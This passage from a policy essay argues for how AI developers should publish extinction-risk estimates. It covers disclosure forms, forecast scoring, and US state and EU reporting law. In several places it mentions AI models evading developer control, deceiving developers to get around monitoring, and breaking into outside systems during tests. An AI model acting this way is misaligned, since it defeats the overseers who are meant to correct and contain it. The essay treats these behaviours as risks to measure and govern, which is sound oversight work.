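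| It did one and explained that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the government's higher value for a life, $3 million, received the largest penalty. Viscusi argues that jurors took that figure as a starting point and felt they had to go above it to make the company more careful.

The effect on the size of awards may be less certain than it looks from the medians. Feigenson notes that the difference between companies with and without an analysis was not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and that the geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme answers, was only about one and a half times higher for companies with an analysis. He also suggests that a story about a car company, burn deaths and a cost calculation reminded people of the Ford Pinto, a notorious case from the 1970s, and that they punished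 the company for Ford's behaviour. ExxonMobil paid for part of the research in the book that later included these results. Feigenson still considers the finding among the most interesting in the book.

The carmaker never published its analysis, but the mock jurors learned about it anyway, as a real jury did with GM's memo. Secrecy therefore offers an AI developer limited protection, and its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to make an estimate at all. Viscusi believes American carmakers came to the same conclusion about their own risk analyses. He points to GM's faulty ignition switches, which caused 13 documented deaths. The company's 315-page investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch, and officials had been told to avoid the word "defect". This is suggestive, though a company might avoid bad news even if no jury had ever punished it for an analysis.

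#### What legal protection would change

No one could sue after an extinction, so the developer's legal risk comes from smaller disasters whose probabilities appear in the same calculation. If a developer had estimated a 2% chance that its agents would cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, and they then caused one, the victims' lawyers would cite that estimate in court as evidence that the developer knew of the risk.

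Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for manufacturers. If a company follows the government's methods and finds that a safety feature costs more than it is worth, the company may introduce the analysis at trial but the victims' lawyers may not. If the analysis favours the feature and the company leaves it out, it loses this protection. A 2015 US cybersecurity law offers a loose precedent. It protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats, although IBTimes UK reports that it was due to lapse in early December 2026.

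MacCoun argues in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the jurors' behaviour may reflect a clash between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice, rather than an error. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone knowingly than by oversight, and a legal shield would override that judgement. They have a point about extinction risk. A developer that calculated a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and went ahead has done something worse than one that went ahead unaware of the risk, provided the second had a decent excuse for not knowing.

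A law could respect both views by barring victims' lawyers from using the mere existence of an estimate as a sign of callousness, while letting them use it if the developer broke its own safety limit or understated what its staff believed. Requiring every developer to make an estimate would also help, because none could then escape blame by not making one. In the last row of the table, when the company could show that its analyses had made other parts of its vehicles safer, jurors treated it no more harshly than a company with no analysis. A developer would therefore want to be able to show that a high risk estimate had once made it change its plans.

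### Disclosure with nobody to act on it

The case for publication depends on somebody being able to use the estimate. A warning on a packet of cigarettes lets the buyer decide against them, but nobody can avoid an extinction risk by choosing a different chatbot. If no authority has the power to stop a dangerous model, a developer that publishes its estimate may only be passing the problem to everyone else, who can do nothing about it. The developer can also say afterwards that it warned them. Anthropic's draft prospectus already mentions existential risk, so investors would find it hard to complain that they had not been warned.

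The New York City Council had limited power to obtain an estimate or act on one. It questioned four companies under oath, but couldn't get any of them to give a figure or get SpaceXAI to attend. It is considering bills that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, give whistleblowers a share of fines, and create a city-run "kill switch". But a system trained in another state or country can do harm in New York whatever the Council decides. Federal officials have more power, but the president had already told them that the danger was a hoax.

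This is a strong objection to publication as a substitute for regulation, but a much weaker argument for keeping the number secret, because secrecy leaves the public just as exposed and less able to demand an authority that could protect them. The Council held its hearing less than a month after Coxon's thread, and several members' questions came directly from the September warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked in his testimony for more transparency as well as a slower pace.

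Estimates published before any regulator exists can also be useful to one later. They record what each developer believed when it decided to go ahead, so a developer can't claim after an accident that nobody could have foreseen the danger. A regulator set up three years from now could see which companies had revised their estimates, in which direction, and how soon before a launch.

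## What a published estimate should contain

A developer could publish its estimate as a word, a number or both. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have faced the same choice for decades, and their experience suggests that readers learn much less from a word alone than its author thinks.

### How people read words such as "low"

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him how likely that meant. Kent's answer, about 65 percent, startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Anthropic's staff could likewise agree to call a risk "low" when one of them means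 1 in 100 and another means 1 in a million.

Kent and a colleague made a table assigning odds to five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues liked the table and others laughed at it. Kent called his main opponents "poets" because they thought such definitions gave language a false precision. A survey of analysts in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other terms.

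The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, adopted a table that defines probability terms numerically. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of this scale on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. They read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. One group could consult the table, while the other saw the numbers beside the words in every sentence.

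In every sample, people took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people interpreted the words as the IPCC did, or 40% when they also saw the numbers. So a glossary at the back of a risk report probably wouldn't stop readers from misinterpreting "low". The number needs to appear beside the word every time, and even then many people will misread the word.

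Budescu would also redefine the IPCC's terms to match how people already use them. That can't work for extinction risk, because no everyday phrase means "17 in a million". Even the lowest grade on Kent's scale stops at about 2%.

The participants in these experiments weren't reading about extinction, so it is a guess that they would misread "low" in the same direction. If they did, a developer that called a tiny risk "low" instead of giving a number would frighten people unnecessarily.

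Wording can also change how strong the evidence seems. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared terms such as "unlikely" with terms such as "a small probability" that express the same odds. People thought "unlikely" reflected less scientific agreement and weaker evidence. A developer that calls extinction "unlikely" might therefore suggest that its experts disagree, which could well be true.

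### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

A developer might still worry that a wide range would make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure for unemployment in Britain, tiger numbers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

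On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal warning. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the numbers slightly and verbal warnings reduced it much more. In their fifth experiment, they added a range to the unemployment rate in a live BBC News article and found no significant loss of trust.

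Those figures described the present or recent past, but an extinction estimate is a forecast. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similarly small effect for projections of COVID-19 deaths. They also cite an earlier study in which a range for future deaths lowered people's trust in scientists, so the evidence on forecasts is mixed.

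The ranges in these experiments were also far narrower than a developer would need. The widest range in Kerr and colleagues' first study was 10% to 34%, while the top of an honest range for extinction risk might be 40 times the bottom. Most of the sources were official, and readers may place less trust in a company with a product to sell. But the results give a developer no reason to prefer a vague statement of doubt to a range.

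### The items on the form

A published estimate needs enough detail for readers to know what it measures and to challenge it. A standard form would help by preventing each developer from choosing the definition that flatters it most.

#### What the number covers

A published estimate should first state the event and the period it covers. The event here is human extinction in which the model plays a decisive part. The period should specify how long after the model's withdrawal a death still counts.

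The form should also name the uses the estimate covers and those it leaves out, because Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk managers have to look beyond a system's intended uses to foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. It should include internal deployment from the first day, which is feasible, since Anthropic's August report covered Model 2.

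#### The estimate and its parts

A published estimate should include a range as well as the mean, which is the figure that decisions should use. Every developer should use the same unit, preferably "in a million", because 17 in a million and 2 in a million are easier to compare than 1 in 59,000 and 1 in 500,000.

The estimate should list each scenario's contribution separately, with one line for scenarios that nobody has worked out in detail. If only the total is published, a fall in the risk of misuse could hide a rise in the risk of losing control. Each contribution should be given as a mean, because the scenarios' means add up to the mean of the total, while their medians generally don't add up to its median.

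A published estimate should also give, on a separate line, the chance that the whole analysis is wrong. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, one word expressed both the risk and the company's doubts about its analysis. A rating can also fail to show such doubts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, observes that the rating for automated R&D was "low" but that the company held it with noticeably less conviction. Separate lines would show whether the risk estimate or the company's confidence in its analysis had changed.

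#### Comparisons

A published estimate should give both total and marginal risk, and state the baseline for the marginal figure. The marginal risk alone can make a model look harmless, and the total alone doesn't show how much risk withholding the model would avoid. Anthropic's August report discusses both, which thezvi welcomed.

The estimate should state how the risk has changed since the previous model, because comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures. The developer should recalculate the old model's risk with the new method and explain what caused the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more harm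 if it fails. If a new model is half as likely to have a harmful goal but eight times as likely to be able to act on it successfully, the risk is four times as high.

#### Other people's estimates

The official figure should come with the spread of staff estimates. Kent's colleagues learned how much their estimates differed only because he asked each of them for odds. The developer, or preferably an outsider, should collect the estimates privately before any discussion and publish all of them, along with the number of people who declined. Named answers would let the public hold people to account, but an employee who fears for their job may answer more honestly if anonymous, so the form should allow both.

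An outside reviewer should also contribute a number. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR mostly assesses whether the company's argument supports its conclusion. A reviewer who has just read someone else's "very low" may find it hard to form an independent estimate, and would do better to write one down before seeing the developer's, then revise it and publish both versions. Somebody also has to commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but, thezvi notes, did not.

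#### Redactions and revisions

The form should list what the developer removed from the public version, why, and who reviewed the removals. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions' scope and justification, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to any disagreement. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew nothing else was missing.

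That check improved the report. METR's conclusions depended on some hidden evidence about how much more capable one model was than another, so METR asked Anthropic to summarise it. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

According to The Next Web, a copy of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code took 24 minutes to check the draft of the August report for omissions and excessive redactions. Such a review may catch things that people miss, but it can't replace an outsider's, since the report is about whether models like Mythos 5 are trustworthy.

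The last entry lists the events that would lead the developer to revise the estimate. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the company's assessment. Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a discussion of how the risk has changed, either when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of deciding that an internal one is in scope. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses it of missing such a deadline. Vague triggers make disputes like this more likely, so the form should name events that an outsider could recognise and a date by which the new estimate is due. The developer should also keep the old version online. METR did this with its review of Anthropic's February report, publishing the original and the update together with an appendix on the differences.

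### The form filled in for an invented model

Everything in this table is invented, including the model. The first scenario, in which a model acts on its own, uses the chain of events from the earlier calculation and its mean risk of 4.4 in a million.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | Every human dies, with the model playing a decisive part; the model is in use during 2027, and deaths count until the end of 2036 |
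| Uses covered | Training, internal use, release through the developer's own service, and theft of the weights; the developer does not publish the weights |
| Estimate if the analysis is sound | Mean 7 in a million; 90% range 0.6 to 25 in a million |
| Contribution of each scenario | Model acts against its developer's wishes: 4.4 in a million. People use it to make a biological weapon: 2 in a million (40 without safeguards). Everything else: 0.6 in a million |
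| Chance that the analysis is wrong | 1%, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 if it is |
| Total risk from the model's own actions and misuse | 17 in a million |
| Further risk from its help in building a successor | 300 in a million |
| Marginal risk of release | 3 in a million, compared with internal use only while a named rival's model stays on sale |
| Change since the previous model | Up from 2 to 7 in a million, before allowing for a flawed analysis |
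| Staff estimates of the total, without help to a successor | 15 asked, 15 answered anonymously: lowest 0.01, median 5, highest 3,000 in a million |
| Outside reviewer's estimate of the same total | 60 in a million before seeing the developer's figure, 45 afterwards |
| Redactions | Four passages on biological safeguards and one on training; the reviewer read all five and considered one material |
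| Events that trigger a new estimate within 30 days | The model gains unauthorised access to an outside system; a safeguard is off for over a week; someone steals the weights; a new use gives the model more access |

The total is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 17 in a million. The developer thinks public release accounts for about 9 of the 17, and that the rival's model would do the same damage in two thirds of those cases. This leaves a marginal risk of 3 in a million. The developer also estimates a 0.3% chance that it will build a fatal successor within the period, and a one in ten chance that this model's work was essential to that system.

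The developer could truthfully report a risk of 3 in a million or one of 317 in a million. Requiring it to publish every line prevents it from choosing which figure to report. The successor's line should stay separate because it is so large and depends so heavily on systems that don't exist. If the model's own risk rose tenfold from 17 in a million, the combined figure would rise by only about half, and readers might miss a serious change in the model itself.

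One of the 15 staff members answered 3,000, which is enough to put the group's average at 200 or more, far above the official figure. That person might be badly wrong or might know about a problem that the official analysis missed. The developer should have to explain why it didn't give the answer more weight, but readers who saw only the median wouldn't know to ask.

### Scoring the forecaster on smaller events

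An extinction forecast can never be scored in time to help, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and survival hardly distinguishes a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over some period at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 in 100, and a reader initially considers them equally likely to be right. If the period passes safely, the reader should raise the first forecaster's chance of being right only from 50% to 50.25%.

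The same people can forecast events that are common enough to check. For each event, the Brier score is

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts for the first half of 2027.

| Event | Happened? | Developer's forecast and score | Reviewer's forecast and score |
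|---|---|---|---|
| A model gains unauthorised access to an outside system | Yes | 30%: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | 60%: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| A safeguard is off for over a week before staff notice | No | 20%: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 30%: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Outside testers get past the internal monitoring within 100 hours | Yes | 60%: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 80%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.23 | 0.10 |

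The reviewer did better, but with only three events that could easily be luck. A larger set would show whether the developer is well calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of the events it rates at 10% happen. If it gave 10% to each of 50 independent events and was well calibrated, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of 12 or more happening. If 12 did happen, readers would have good reason to think its other estimates of danger were too low as well.

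The events should test links in the extinction chain, such as the chance that monitoring fails, and have probabilities of perhaps 5% to 95%, because the Brier score barely distinguishes tiny numbers. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.000001 and one of 1 in a million scores even closer to zero. A good record would therefore increase confidence in the early links but leave the last ones, from escape to extinction, almost untested. A bad record would be more informative, since a developer that misjudges its own monitoring probably shouldn't be trusted to estimate extinction risk.

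Somebody independent has to define the forecast events and decide whether they happened. After Anthropic disclosed its three hacking incidents, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully explained which period, models and kinds of test it had reviewed. Nobody could score a forecast about "serious incidents" without those details.

A public database could help determine whether predicted events occurred. The incident monitor behind OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) classifies news about AI as incidents or hazards. But the entry's AI-generated summary attributes the decision not to release Model 2 to safety concerns, whereas Anthropic told Axios that it had never intended to release the model. A person would need to check such entries before anyone used them to score predictions.

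Scores must also stay open to correction, because a developer can overlook a failure for months, as Anthropic did with its contractors' missing bioweapon filters and its January hacking incident. A forecaster who had predicted no such failures would have looked accurate for most of that time. A developer therefore has a reason not to search too hard for its own failures, so the outside reviewer should also be able to search the records.

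### Full publication or a public summary

If a developer published its whole analysis, anyone could look for mistakes in it. Outsiders with no special access have found weaknesses in Anthropic's public reports, and a small group of approved reviewers might miss the same problems the company does. But full publication would also help attackers and competitors, and a developer that expected to publish everything might write less down.

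If a developer publishes a summary and shares a confidential full version with reviewers, the reviewers can see more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a non-public supplement from Anthropic that included an internal review and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. Other readers have to take the supplement's contents on trust.

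A separately written summary is also risky because its wording can differ from the full version's, as it did in the system card for Mythos 5. If the full version is confidential, outsiders may never notice the difference.

It would be better for the developer to write one full version, give it to the reviewer, and publish the same text with the sensitive passages blacked out. Each redaction should come with a short reason and the reviewer's view of whether it affects the estimate. Anthropic's February report goes some way towards this, since its table of contents includes even a fully redacted appendix. But listing a redacted appendix is useful only if someone independent explains how much depends on the missing text.

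The developer should never redact the numbers on the form, because the public needs them most. It might need to merge a few scenarios, for example if the exact figure for biological misuse would reveal a new weakness, but the total should still include them. The developer can keep its methods secret where it has to, while the reviewer confirms that the confidential analysis leads to the published number.

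## What the law requires developers to report

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to publish the probability that a model causes human extinction. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require some account of catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply without giving a number, although the EU comes closest to requiring one.

### More than 50 deaths or $1 billion

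The first American state law of this kind was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

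The incident also has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

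The law puts human extinction in the same category as an accident that kills 51 people, although extinction would kill about 164 million times as many people as the threshold requires. A developer can therefore meet the law's standard for assessing "catastrophic risk" without considering how likely extinction is.

The text does not settle whether the definition includes a model's help in building a dangerous successor. The definition requires a developer's use of one model to contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", which could be the successor, and on that reading the help counts. But a developer could argue that nobody can foresee what an unbuilt model will do, or that the risk belongs in the successor's own assessment.

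New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. They also copied California's rules on who is covered. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

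### What California's law produces

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, the risk from internal use, and how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law does not require a risk threshold, so a developer never has to name a probability that it would consider too high.

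The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. When the bill was before the California Assembly, its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

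The third document is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The requirement covers models that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual public report that the Office must produce from 2027 covers only safety incidents.

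Even that annual report will be of little use for checking a developer's forecasts, because it will combine incidents and omit company names. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control and theft of the weights count only if they result in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but these incidents seem to fall outside the definition because nobody was hurt.

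#### The framework as a binding promise

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer promised in that framework to estimate the probability of extinction before every release, California could fine it for failing to do so. This is the only way the law could currently compel anyone to produce such an estimate, and it depends on the developer volunteering, which a company has reason not to do if it expects to regret the promise. The developer could also delete the promise later if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

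#### What a false statement costs

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5, which gave the risk as "low" when the body of the document gave it as "very low", would presumably be exempt as an honest mistake.

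The exception should also protect a developer whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong. It would not protect one that calculated a 1 in 1,000 risk and announced 1 in a million. Still, a number is easier to prove false than a word like "low", because the state would first have to establish what "low" meant. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the word, which probably makes developers a little less likely to publish estimates.

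Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for being considered large.

Someone also has to discover the false statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does make tips easier by barring developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee who knew that a published estimate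 understated the company's own calculation could use either route, but these protections don't cover telling a newspaper.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought it close to California's SB 53, and the two laws now require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how they approach it.

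The bigger differences are in who reads the reports. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers will fund the office in proportionate shares. Developers must submit confidential summaries of internal use every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share those summaries with other parts of government. Its annual report, due from 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this doesn't expose trade secrets or endanger security.

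Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act requires the statement to give ownership, addresses and contact details, as well as "all the information required by the office". The office might one day use that wording to ask for a probability of extinction, though a developer could reasonably object that a form about ownership is the wrong place for one.

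### Illinois and the yearly audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law has the same maximum penalties as New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them.

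The engrossed text (the bill with its amendments written in) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the rules for the audit. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

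The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a thorough framework could pass even if its model appeared dangerous. METR, by contrast, has usually assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion about the risk.

But the ban on false statements is in the same section of the act as the duties the auditor has to check. If an internal memo put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the transparency report called it negligible, an auditor with access to both ought to notice. The auditor would not have to redo the memo's calculation, but would have no estimate to compare with the report if the developer had never made one.

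### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored one of them, said "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Despite the CBS headline, neither law requires developers to have an audit (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026).

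AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, with credentials from the state. A developer that chooses to have an audit may find it easier to limit its legal liability for harm. An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier developers.

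Neither law requires a risk estimate. They are relevant because a competent outsider needs to check any estimate, and before these laws anyone could claim to be qualified.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

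The Act doesn't specify a method. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one in its Safety and Security chapter. Developers can choose not to sign the Code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer that follows the chapter must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the result with risk acceptance criteria it set in advance, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

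The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples range from a score such as "moderate" to a table with percentages on one side and damage in euros on the other. So a developer must estimate a probability, but may express it as "unlikely". The acceptance criteria are tiers of risk, which the developer must define by the model's capabilities and may also define by risk estimates. A developer can therefore meet the Code with the capability thresholds it already uses.

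The developer puts the results in a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report includes the estimates, the reasons for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the triggers for a new estimate proposed in the last section. The developer has to update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks have seriously weakened, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

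The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, with a general description of the results. The developer publishes it only if and to the extent that this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A model that a company keeps in-house would generally need no Model Report, so California's requirement for confidential summaries is broader in this respect.

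These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer to a formal request for information. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

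| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same, for models in New York | Same as California | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
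| What to assess | Catastrophic risk, under the developer's own framework | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Systemic risk, including four named kinds |
| When | At release; internal use every three months | Same | Same | By release, then updates |
| Which officials receive it | Office of Emergency Services (internal use) | Office in the Department of Financial Services (internal use) | Emergency management agency (internal use); also the attorney general (audit) | AI Office |
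| What becomes public | Framework; summary of assessments and results | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Probability required | No | No | No | Yes, but words are enough |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading answers to formal requests |

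### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion estimates that its new model has a 10 in a million chance of causing human extinction in each year of use. The developer attributes 6 of the 10 to the model escaping control while the company's staff are using it, and 4 to customers using it to make a biological weapon. The model is above both computing thresholds, and the company sells it in California and the EU.

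#### In California

The developer first has to decide whether this risk is "material", because SB 53 sets no probability threshold. An expected toll of 82,000 deaths a year sounds material, but a lawyer could argue that an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance is too unlikely to qualify.

The developer has to summarise in its transparency report the assessments it made under its framework, so whether it must include the estimate depends partly on where the estimate came from. If the framework mentions only capability tests, and two employees worked out the 1 in 100,000 in a separate memo, the developer could argue that the memo doesn't belong in the report. If the calculation was part of the framework, the developer has to summarise it and its result, but could probably do so in two sentences, stating that it assessed biological misuse and loss of control and considered both risks low, without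 using the word "extinction".

The developer would report the 6 in a million risk from internal use in its confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, and could again describe it in words instead of giving the number. The developer might then leave this risk out of the public report, although it is more than half of the total.

The developer could not legally announce that the model posed no risk of extinction, because it would know this was false. The fine for doing so would be at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its annual revenue.

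If the developer finds a mistake three months after release and raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000, it doesn't have to publish a new transparency report unless it releases another model or substantially modifies this one. It can leave the word "low", which it wrote in good faith, on its website, but it could hardly rely on that defence if it repeated the claim after finding the mistake. California's emergency officials might learn of the change from the next confidential summary, but only as far as it concerned internal use.

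#### In the EU

The developer would have to give the AI Office its estimates in the Model Report. The Code organises them by type of risk, so the 6 in a million a year would appear under loss of control and the 4 under weapons. Extinction has no separate entry, and each entry would probably cover smaller disasters as well. The developer could report the loss-of-control estimate as a number or as "very unlikely" with "critical" severity.

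A developer would also have to explain why it considered the risk acceptable. If its criterion was that the model must not be able to copy itself to outside computers, the developer could show that the model had been unable to do so in tests, again without giving a probability.

When the estimate rose to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to update the Model Report if the mistake had seriously weakened its reasons for going ahead, and a tenfold increase might well do that. If the AI Office suspected that "very unlikely" was based on a precise calculation, it could ask for the calculation. A misleading answer could bring a fine of 3% of turnover, or $300 million, 300 times the Californian maximum.

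So the AI Office could obtain the figure of 1 in 100,000 if it knew to ask, while the public in both places would most likely see a word instead of a number. Neither law prohibits the developer from publishing the number, and SB 53 encourages disclosures that go beyond the industry's best practice.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the September 2026 White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

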